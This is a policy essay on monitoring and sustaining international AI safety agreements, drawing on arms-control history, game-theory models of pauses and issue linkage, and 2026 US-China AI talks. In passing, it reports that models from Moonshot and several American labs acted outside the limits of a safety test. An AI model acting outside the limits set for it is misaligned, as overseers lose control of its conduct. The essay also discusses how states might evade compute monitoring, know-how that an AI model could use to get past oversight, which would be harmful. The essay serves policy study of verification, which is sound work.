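Their evidence comes from three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, nearly always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him. That agency was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and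 the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed the inspections that wider limits would have needed, partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies Britain had.

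The INF Treaty has been cited as a success. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators settled for access to fewer places and a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles as they left without revealing details of permitted ones. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would catch enough.

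### How far the argument goes

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) interprets the Iraqi case differently. It argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped because new disclosures made an end to sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. On this view, better protection for Saddam's secrets would not have been enough, because Iraq gained nothing by telling the truth. Coe and Vaynman's claim that thorough inspections could have satisfied Washington also rests partly on the success of the Iraq Survey Group, which worked in Iraq only after the invasion had removed the regime.

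Governments sometimes refuse an agreement for reasons unrelated to secrets. In the long dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, one explanation was that American administrations wanted to keep testing. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home would have less to object to if intrusive inspections were safe. That may be true of hawks who fear cheating, but not of those who want the weapons. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role and argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

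AI rivals may also have different aims from nuclear rivals. War on the Rocks points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects the AI race to end in a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept parity, even if inspections have no downside for it.

### What a lab would expose

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst when the thing to be inspected is close to other secrets, and nearly everything in an AI company is.

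| Secret | Why an inspector might want access | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | To test the model and study its internal workings | Run the model or remove its safeguards |
| Training methods | To confirm what a group of chips was doing | Build a better model of its own |
| Unreleased capabilities | To find out whether a model is dangerous | Learn how far behind it is and time its own release |
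| Known weaknesses | To check that the lab is fixing them | Attack the model or warn customers off it |

An AI lab has some reasons to be more cautious about inspections than a missile factory does. Someone who sees a missile still needs years and a factory to build one, but a stolen set of weights is already a working model. A useful training method may be short enough for an inspector to remember, so searching inspectors as they leave wouldn't protect it. And a company that is ahead of its competitor has more to lose from mutual inspection, even if both allow the same access.

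The computing hardware is easier to inspect than the software. Large data centres, like the warships of the 1920s, are big and take a long time to build. Their use is harder to see, since the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones. A ban on large data centres would be easy to check, but it would shut down much of the AI business.

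### A pause that gets harder to monitor

Adequate monitoring may cost rivals too much even if they have no secrets to protect. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates when this would happen during a 36-month pause in AI development by two countries, one of which starts six months behind. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
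| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This example is a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs depend on assumed risks of catastrophe. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and a catastrophe would leave it with neither. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, they split control equally and each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that successfully cheats by advancing while the other pauses takes all the control and gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

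If one country discovers the other's secret programme in time, it restarts its own and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would leave it with only 0.6. If P is the chance of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 1.0P + 3.2(1 − P), or P ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 percent

Such a modest chance of detection is enough because cheating gains only 0.7 compared with cooperating if it succeeds, and loses 1.5 if the other side discovers it.

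For the leader, "in time" means before the follower catches up, which takes w months. At the start of the pause, w is 12. Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383/w, which is the deterrence bound. At the start of the pause, this requires only one finding every 31 months on average.

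The participation bound is the most monitoring the countries will accept. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. This bound equals the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence when w is 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up any faster, deterring it would require more monitoring than the countries would accept.

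The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. Both countries keep adding chips while their models stay frozen, and total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme therefore moves faster the later it starts.

| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
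| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the countries stop being willing to pay for monitoring after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The time left in the pause sets that limit, because after that month the pause would end before a cheat could catch up and the model no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never start cooperating.

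Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond. If it needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Near equals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. The countries can gain time by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research. In one example, this makes cooperation safer and extends it to month 25.5.

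These dates rest on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts, and the paper says no evidence guides its values for survival and control. It also tests payoffs that use the catastrophe risks from its own simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The more general finding, that the time to respond can shrink while the visible gap stays the same, depends much less on these choices.

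Deterrence at the threshold is also fragile. A country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time, and governments that misjudge the odds, or value control more than they do in the model, might well try. Reducing the success rate to 10 percent would require six times as much monitoring and take 5.2 points from each country at the start, more than the 1.5 points the agreement is worth. The most monitoring they would accept at that stage catches 49 percent of attempts.

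The model leaves out false alarms and the security costs that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. It sets the cost of each unit of monitoring at 27, and with the other inputs unchanged, the agreement fails from the start if that cost exceeds 47. By this rough calculation, the pause would never begin if each country's losses from exposed secrets exceeded about three-quarters of its monitoring cost.

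### Showing compliance without showing everything

Chemical companies have long worried that inspectors could expose their trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets one member state request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. Under rules known as managed access, the inspected state may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances, so that a sample doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. It can also ask inspectors to enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so the procedure has been practised but not tested in a real dispute.

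The same ideas apply to AI. An inspector can ask a yes-or-no question, look at a random sample, or use an instrument that measures only what the agreement covers. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one such measure for chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers customers' questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to enter the building, but they wouldn't have to see any code.

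Another method is to have a data centre's operator declare which jobs its chips ran. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. Power meters or other sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips did. This protects secrets only if the trusted cluster doesn't leak the code and data that inspectors run on it.

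A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, may be the most useful tool for labs that test each other's models. It would hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the model's owner. The chip could also confirm that the weights match those in the model the lab actually uses. Nvidia's chips already have features of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

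*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the options into six layers, three technical and three based on people, so that anyone cheating would have to get past several independent checks. The table combines these layers with the measures from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it involves | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now |
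| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Possible now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Possible now |
| National intelligence | Each state uses spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already exists |
| Bandwidth limits | Inspectors restrict connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
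| Sealed testing | Approved code tests a model without exposing it | Basic features exist but need stronger security |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether declared jobs account for all computing | Needs better sensors, trusted clusters and ways to spot faked jobs |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with declared jobs | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
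| On-chip records | Chips keep secure logs of their own activity | Needs major research and perhaps new chips |

The methods that are ready tend to be intrusive or to give the least certain results. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods should protect confidentiality better, but according to the 2025 report, a determined cheat will probably be able to get around them until research has advanced a good deal. Scher and Thiergart think engineers might need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure device that could be added to existing chips. They also argue that access can often replace missing technology, so governments that wanted an agreement soon could send people into data centres. That is true, but those people could then see confidential information.

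Some of the technical work has advanced quickly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would be hard to tell what chips were doing from their power use. The 2026 power-meter test described earlier can now tell well enough to expose most long, disguised training runs.

Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because a cheat could spread one training run over many small sites. Few companies make advanced chips, which makes them easier to track. A lab can also comply fully with a limit on computing power or a test score and still build something dangerous if the limit was badly chosen.

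A monitoring device that reads the traffic between chips might also copy a model, and each side will suspect the other of having hidden a way to do so. Both would want to inspect the design and then confirm that the finished device matches it. According to the 2025 report, researchers still need to find a reliable way to confirm this for chips.

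## How quarrels over other issues break safety agreements

In July 2024 China called off nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan. China didn't accuse the United States of breaking any promise about nuclear weapons, so better inspections or clearer definitions could not have saved the talks.

Issue linkage has damaged several safety agreements this way. In theory it can also hold agreements together, and governments often link issues on purpose.

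### What linkage can add

The simplest use of linkage is to get a deal signed. Tollison and Willett (1979) argued in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* that governments can combine two deals that would each leave one side worse off. Suppose strict duties to report AI incidents benefit the United States by 4 points and harm China by 1, while licences to buy advanced chips benefit China by 3 points and harm the United States by 2. China would refuse the first deal on its own and the United States would refuse the second, but the package leaves both countries 2 points better off. The package is also fragile, because if Washington later withdraws the licences, China is left with only the reporting duties, which make it a point worse off.

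Linkage can also help to enforce a deal. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether firms that compete in several markets find it easier to collude. Linking the markets raises both the penalty for cheating and the gain from it. A firm that cheats in one market can expect punishment in all of them, so a firm that decides to cheat will do so everywhere at once.

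The effect depends on whether one of the agreements gives more incentive to comply than it needs. Suppose two governments have two agreements and a discount factor of 0.4. The first agreement covers safety testing and has the usual payoffs, so a government that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. In the second, the governments promise to warn each other of AI incidents. A government that hides an incident gains only half a point, but it also loses 2 points a round if the warnings stop. At this discount factor, losing 2 points in every later round is equivalent to losing 2 × 0.4/0.6, or about 1.33 points, today.

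| | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 2.0 | 1.33 | No |
| Incident warnings alone | 0.5 | 1.33 | Yes, with 0.83 to spare |
| Both, linked | 2.5 | 2.67 | Yes |

The governments can't sustain the testing agreement on its own, but they can if they link it to the warnings, where they have more incentive to cooperate than they need. Linking lowers the minimum discount factor needed to sustain testing from 0.5 to about 0.38.

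Now suppose both agreements are testing agreements. Cheating in both gains 4 points and later costs 2.67, which is the same ratio as before. With n identical agreements, cooperation holds if

2n ≤ 2n × δ/(1 − δ)

The n cancels, so the condition is still δ ≥ 1/2. Bernheim and Whinston proved more generally that meeting in more markets doesn't help firms collude if the firms are identical, the markets are identical and costs per unit are constant. It helps when the markets differ, for instance because firms detect price cuts faster in one of them, or when each firm has lower costs in a different market.

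The spare incentive in one agreement may also be too small to sustain the other. At a discount factor of 0.3, a government that cheats on both of the linked agreements in the table gains 2.5 points and loses only 1.71. If the governments have vowed that any breach will end both agreements, they also lose the incident-warning agreement, which would have survived alone at any discount factor above 0.2.

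### One alarm, five agreements

So far each side has seen exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that two governments have five agreements, each with the same alarm as before (5 percent false alarms, 60 percent detection). If any alarm ends cooperation in all five areas, and the errors are independent, the chance that a false alarm ends everything in a given round is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

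If the five agreements are separate, each has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten rounds, so three survive on average. If they are linked, there is an 8 percent chance that all five survive, and otherwise none does.

Matsushima (2001) shows in *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion* that firms that meet in enough markets can get close to full collusion without being extremely patient, even though they monitor each other imperfectly in every market. They do this by judging the signals from all the markets together, much as two labs can count alarms over ten rounds instead of reacting to each one.

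Five areas are enough to see the effect. The next table compares rules for ending cooperation permanently. The last column gives the average payoff per agreement per round at a discount factor of 0.9. Full cooperation would earn 3.

| Rule | False collapse, per round | Chance of catching a cheat in one area | Chance of catching a cheat in all five | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm ends only its own agreement | 5% for each | 60% | 99% in at least one | 2.38 |
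| Any alarm ends all five | 23% | 67% | 99% | 1.66 |
| Two alarms in a round end all five | 2.3% | 12% | 91% | 2.66 |
| Three alarms in a round end all five | 0.1% | 0.9% | 68% | Fails to deter |

Requiring two alarms works best. Honest governments rarely trigger two, and although the rule usually misses cheating in a single area, the risk of losing all five agreements is enough to deter it. Requiring three alarms is too lenient. Cheating in one area then raises the chance of collapse by less than one percentage point, so the expected loss is about 0.7 points, compared with a gain of 2.

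Linkage therefore does harm when any one alarm can end everything, but it can help when the parties weigh the alarms together and the alarms' errors are mostly independent. If all five alarms rely on the same bad intelligence source, they will sound together, and requiring two alarms will be no better than requiring one.

The signals also have to be evidence of cheating. If a dispute over Taiwan is just as likely when China is keeping an AI agreement as when it is breaking it, treating the dispute as a warning of a breach only adds noise. But conduct elsewhere is sometimes informative. An invasion may show that a rival is more aggressive than it seemed, which is a reason to doubt its other promises. American politicians argued about whether to draw that conclusion in the winter of 1979–80.

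### SALT II and the invasion of Afghanistan

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December. Carter said in a television interview that the invasion had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else during his presidency, and on 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

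Carter gave the invasion as the reason in his letter to the Senate, so the link is well documented. It is less certain that the Senate would have ratified the treaty without the invasion. Ratification needed a two-thirds vote, and the Foreign Relations Committee had approved SALT II by only 9 votes to 6. In December, before the invasion, ten members of the Armed Services Committee had backed a report that described the treaty as contrary to national security, while the other seven abstained.

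An earlier quarrel had held up the Senate's debate on the SALT II treaty. In August 1979 American intelligence identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and several senators said they couldn't support the treaty while it stayed there. Officials then worked out that Soviet troops had been on the island since the early 1960s. The alarm was false and concerned a matter the treaty didn't cover, but it used up weeks in which the Senate might have voted before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

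Both countries kept to most of the limits anyway. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had a missile submarine dismantled so that a new one wouldn't put the United States over a limit. Restraint suited both sides because neither wanted to pay to match a faster build-up by the other. But the Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers when it signed, and because the treaty was never ratified, it never made the cut of roughly 250 that the treaty would have required.

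Observance ended because of a dispute about compliance. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden new missile and encrypting its test data, and in May 1986 he announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. The United States exceeded one of them that November by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. By then the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had ratified it. Informal observance had lasted almost seven years after the invasion stopped the formal agreement.

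### China and arms sales to Taiwan

China has linked issues more openly. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking and other matters. It presented these steps as a response to her visit. Climate talks resumed within months, but high-level military talks did not resume for more than a year.

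The United States and China held their first arms-control talks in almost five years in November 2023. In July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China had stopped discussing a second round because American arms sales to Taiwan had destroyed the political atmosphere for it. Lin added that the talks could continue if the United States respected China's core interests.

China said it called off the talks over Taiwan, but that may not have been its main reason. American officials had complained that China never gave a substantive answer to the proposals they made in 2023. China's nuclear arsenal was growing but still much smaller than the American one, so China had little to gain from talks that might lead to limits or disclosure, and it lost almost nothing by ending them. The talks offered it no spare incentive, in the sense used above, so almost any quarrel would have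 been enough to end them.

Other cooperation on nuclear risk continued. In September 2024 China notified the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Two months later the two presidents issued their statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both steps served China's interests, because an unannounced launch could frighten other nuclear powers and the statement required no inspections.

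### What Russia suspended, and what it kept

The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after launching the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In his speech, he complained that the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. He said it was absurd to expect Russia to let American inspectors into those same bases.

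That complaint was partly about the war and partly about a real problem with inspections, the fear that inspectors will learn how to attack what they inspect. The dispute over inspections had also begun before Putin's speech. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia blocked their return, saying that sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The United States declared Russia in breach of the treaty three weeks before the suspension.

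| Part of the arrangement | What happened after February 2023 |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections, up to 18 a year by each side | They never resumed |
| Twice-yearly data on each side's forces | Russia stopped sending its data, and the United States did the same |
| Notices about the movement and status of weapons | Russia stopped, and the United States followed in June 2023 |
| Meetings of the treaty's commission | None took place |
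| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Both governments said they would keep to them |
| Warnings of missile launches | Both continued them under a separate agreement from 1988 |

The limits stayed in force, but the exchange of information stopped. A government can withhold data in protest without spending money or starting an arms race, while breaking a limit costs money and invites the other side to do the same. Without the data, it was harder to tell whether Russia was complying. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of the previous year, but that it could not be sure.

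The two countries also lost time because of the suspension. In June 2023 the Biden administration offered talks without preconditions on what should replace the treaty. Russia refused, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in January 2024 that arms control couldn't be separated from Western support for Ukraine. New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so they needed a new agreement by February 2026.

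New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead. A week later, Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, so restraint depended on statements that neither side could check through inspections. The war in Ukraine was only part of the reason the treaty wasn't replaced, since Trump also wanted China included. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin discussed nuclear arms together for the first time, according to the Associated Press article *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026).

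A similar suspension would probably do more damage to an AI agreement. When Russia stopped sending data, the United States could still count missile silos and submarines from space. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what a model inside it can do. A government that cut off inspections and test results over an unrelated quarrel would leave its rival with few ways to check compliance besides spying.

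### The American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The talks shared an agenda with other disputes from the start. In July, Asia Times predicted that frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection would top the agenda at the next summit, in Washington in September.

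The first session was part of a trade negotiation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that they covered both subjects. The Chinese Commerce Ministry was more specific. It described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round dealt with tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce. (The Biden administration had held a separate AI dialogue with China in Geneva in 2024.)

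Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. Their governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) lists other results of the summit, including a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of the trade truce. The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry kept calling it an AI dialogue.

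Neither government explained the channel's purpose in detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted to limit the dialogue and warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

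Chinese negotiators apparently hoped to settle some of the details in November. A person involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the next round would address specific problems. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested first agreeing on a definition of a major risk, then setting rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one.

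### What happened in November

No public record shows that the formal November exchange took place, and neither government has announced any result from it. Official statements from that month differ slightly. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides had begun work on a new round and were setting up the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

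A week later the exchange still had no date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month. Officials may have met quietly, or counted their technical conversations as the promised exchange.

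Officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). After the two leaders met there on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is an understanding between leaders, known mainly from Bessent's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how it would work. Nothing links it to the dialogue due that month.

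### Linked, or only at the same time?

Two other disputes ran alongside these talks. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). During talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

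There is no evidence that the chip rules spoiled the November round. The exchange had no date even before the rules came out, neither government has connected the two, and the presidents met as planned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent saying that the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". Bessent had an interest in saying so, but events fit the claim so far. The distillation accusations came 12 days before the New York talks, which went ahead and led to the incident channel.

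The tie to trade is different, because the Chinese government itself put the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism. This is a documented institutional link, but it isn't evidence that either side has made AI safety conditional on tariffs. It may have helped, since it gave AI a place in meetings that senior officials already wanted to hold. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If trade relations collapse and the consultations stop, the AI dialogue will need another forum.

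Taiwan is harder to classify. At one meeting in Shenzhen, Xi both called for closer coordination on AI risks and told the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship over Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). He didn't say that AI talks would stop if Washington sold more weapons to the island, but after 2022 and 2024 American officials would be unwise to rule it out. Some in Washington want the United States to reject such linkage. Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* urged Trump not to let arms sales to Taiwan become a bargaining chip in any negotiation with Beijing.

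Chips and distillation would matter to an AI agreement even if no diplomat mentioned them. In *Why Collaborate?*, Ernst Haas (1980) distinguished tactical linkage, in which a government ties issues together for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which the issues affect each other. Taiwan is a tactical link, while chips are a substantive one because a country's supply of them affects how much monitoring a pause needs. Governments can't remove that connection by promising to keep the subjects apart.

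The distillation dispute could also interfere with incident reports. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in the summer of 2026 a model made by Moonshot, one of the accused companies, acted outside the limits of a safety test, as did models from several American labs. The United States would want a prompt and detailed warning of such a case. But a detailed account of why the model behaved that way might also reveal how Moonshot trained it, which the company would have good reason to leave out. Rival labs face a similar problem when a commercial dispute makes them wary of sharing safety information with each other.

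Both sides benefit from a warning channel and need it most when relations are bad, so it is a poor thing to use as leverage. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to its defence minister. The Chinese defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for the call. If an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other during a crisis over Taiwan, a refused call could leave the victim to assume that the attack was deliberate. The rules for the AI channel could require each government to answer calls even during other disputes, and give the job to technical staff who don't need a minister's permission to answer.

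## Narrow scope: what rival labs test and share

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. On 27 August the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. The commercial quarrel didn't stop the safety work, partly because Anthropic treated them as separate matters.

An agreement's scope is the list of models, tests, data and conduct it covers. A short list gives rivals less to argue about. Suppose each promise in an agreement has a 5 percent chance per round of causing a dispute, independently of the others. An agreement with one promise then has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without a dispute. The chance falls to 36 percent with two promises and to below 2 percent with eight.

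A narrow scope also limits what a tester can learn. A lab that tests only models already on sale, through the same connection customers use, sees little that a paying customer couldn't. This avoids most of the problem Coe and Vaynman described, in which an inspector looking for violations also learns secrets. If the agreement names the accounts and tests it covers, a company angry about something else can end the rest of the business relationship and keep those accounts and tests in place.

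All these savings come from promising less. An agreement may therefore last a long time because it hardly matters.

### Are easy promises worth having?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments may mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that governments keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement isn't very important. Downs and his colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. Parties can usually gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need a stronger threat of punishment.

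SALT II fits this argument well. Both governments observed most of its limits without ratifying it, but the Soviet Union never made the one real cut the treaty would have required. The INF Treaty required much more, since each side had to give up a whole class of missiles and accept inspections.

A small model shows how depth and temptation are related. Suppose each of two labs chooses an amount of restraint x, which costs it x² points a round and gives its rival 4x. If both keep the agreement, each earns 4x − x². A lab that cheats saves x² once, and then the agreement ends and both earn nothing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

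x² ≤ (4x − x²) × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ x/4

The last column of the table adds the worst alarm from the earlier comparison, which sounds in 30 percent of honest rounds and 60 percent of rounds with cheating. The column assumes patient labs and a punishment that hurts both equally. Each lab then loses at least x² × 0.3/0.3, or x², per round to false alarms.

| Restraint (x) | Value per round | Gain from cheating once | Lowest workable δ | Most it can be worth with the bad alarm |
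|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The deepest agreement creates 16 times as much temptation to cheat as the shallowest but is only 2.3 times as valuable. When the labs can see each other clearly, they should still choose the deepest one. With the bad alarm, the deepest agreement is worth nothing and the middle one is best. The model makes shallow agreements look slightly better than they are, because small cheats are usually harder to detect than large ones. A shallow agreement may therefore be sensible for labs that can't monitor each other well, and they could deepen it if their monitoring improved.

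A lab learns little about a rival from seeing it keep an easy promise, however. Suppose lab A thinks there is an even chance that lab B is trustworthy. If trustworthy labs keep an easy promise 99 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones keep it 95 percent of the time, seeing B keep it raises A's confidence from 50 to 51 percent. Seeing B keep ten such promises raises it to 60 percent. Seeing B keep a single harder promise, which trustworthy labs keep 95 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 40 percent, raises it from 50 to 70 percent. Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones works only if the later bargains require more than the first.

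The objection is weaker when fear is what keeps the labs from cooperating, as in the stag hunt. An agreement that reassures both labs can change their behavior a great deal while leaving them almost no temptation to break it. High compliance alone therefore doesn't show that an agreement is shallow, because that depends on what the parties would have done without it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

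In June and July 2025, the two companies each ran their in-house tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software use a model. It compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

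The table gives OpenAI's main results. In its comparisons, o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models count as reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password protection | Keep a secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
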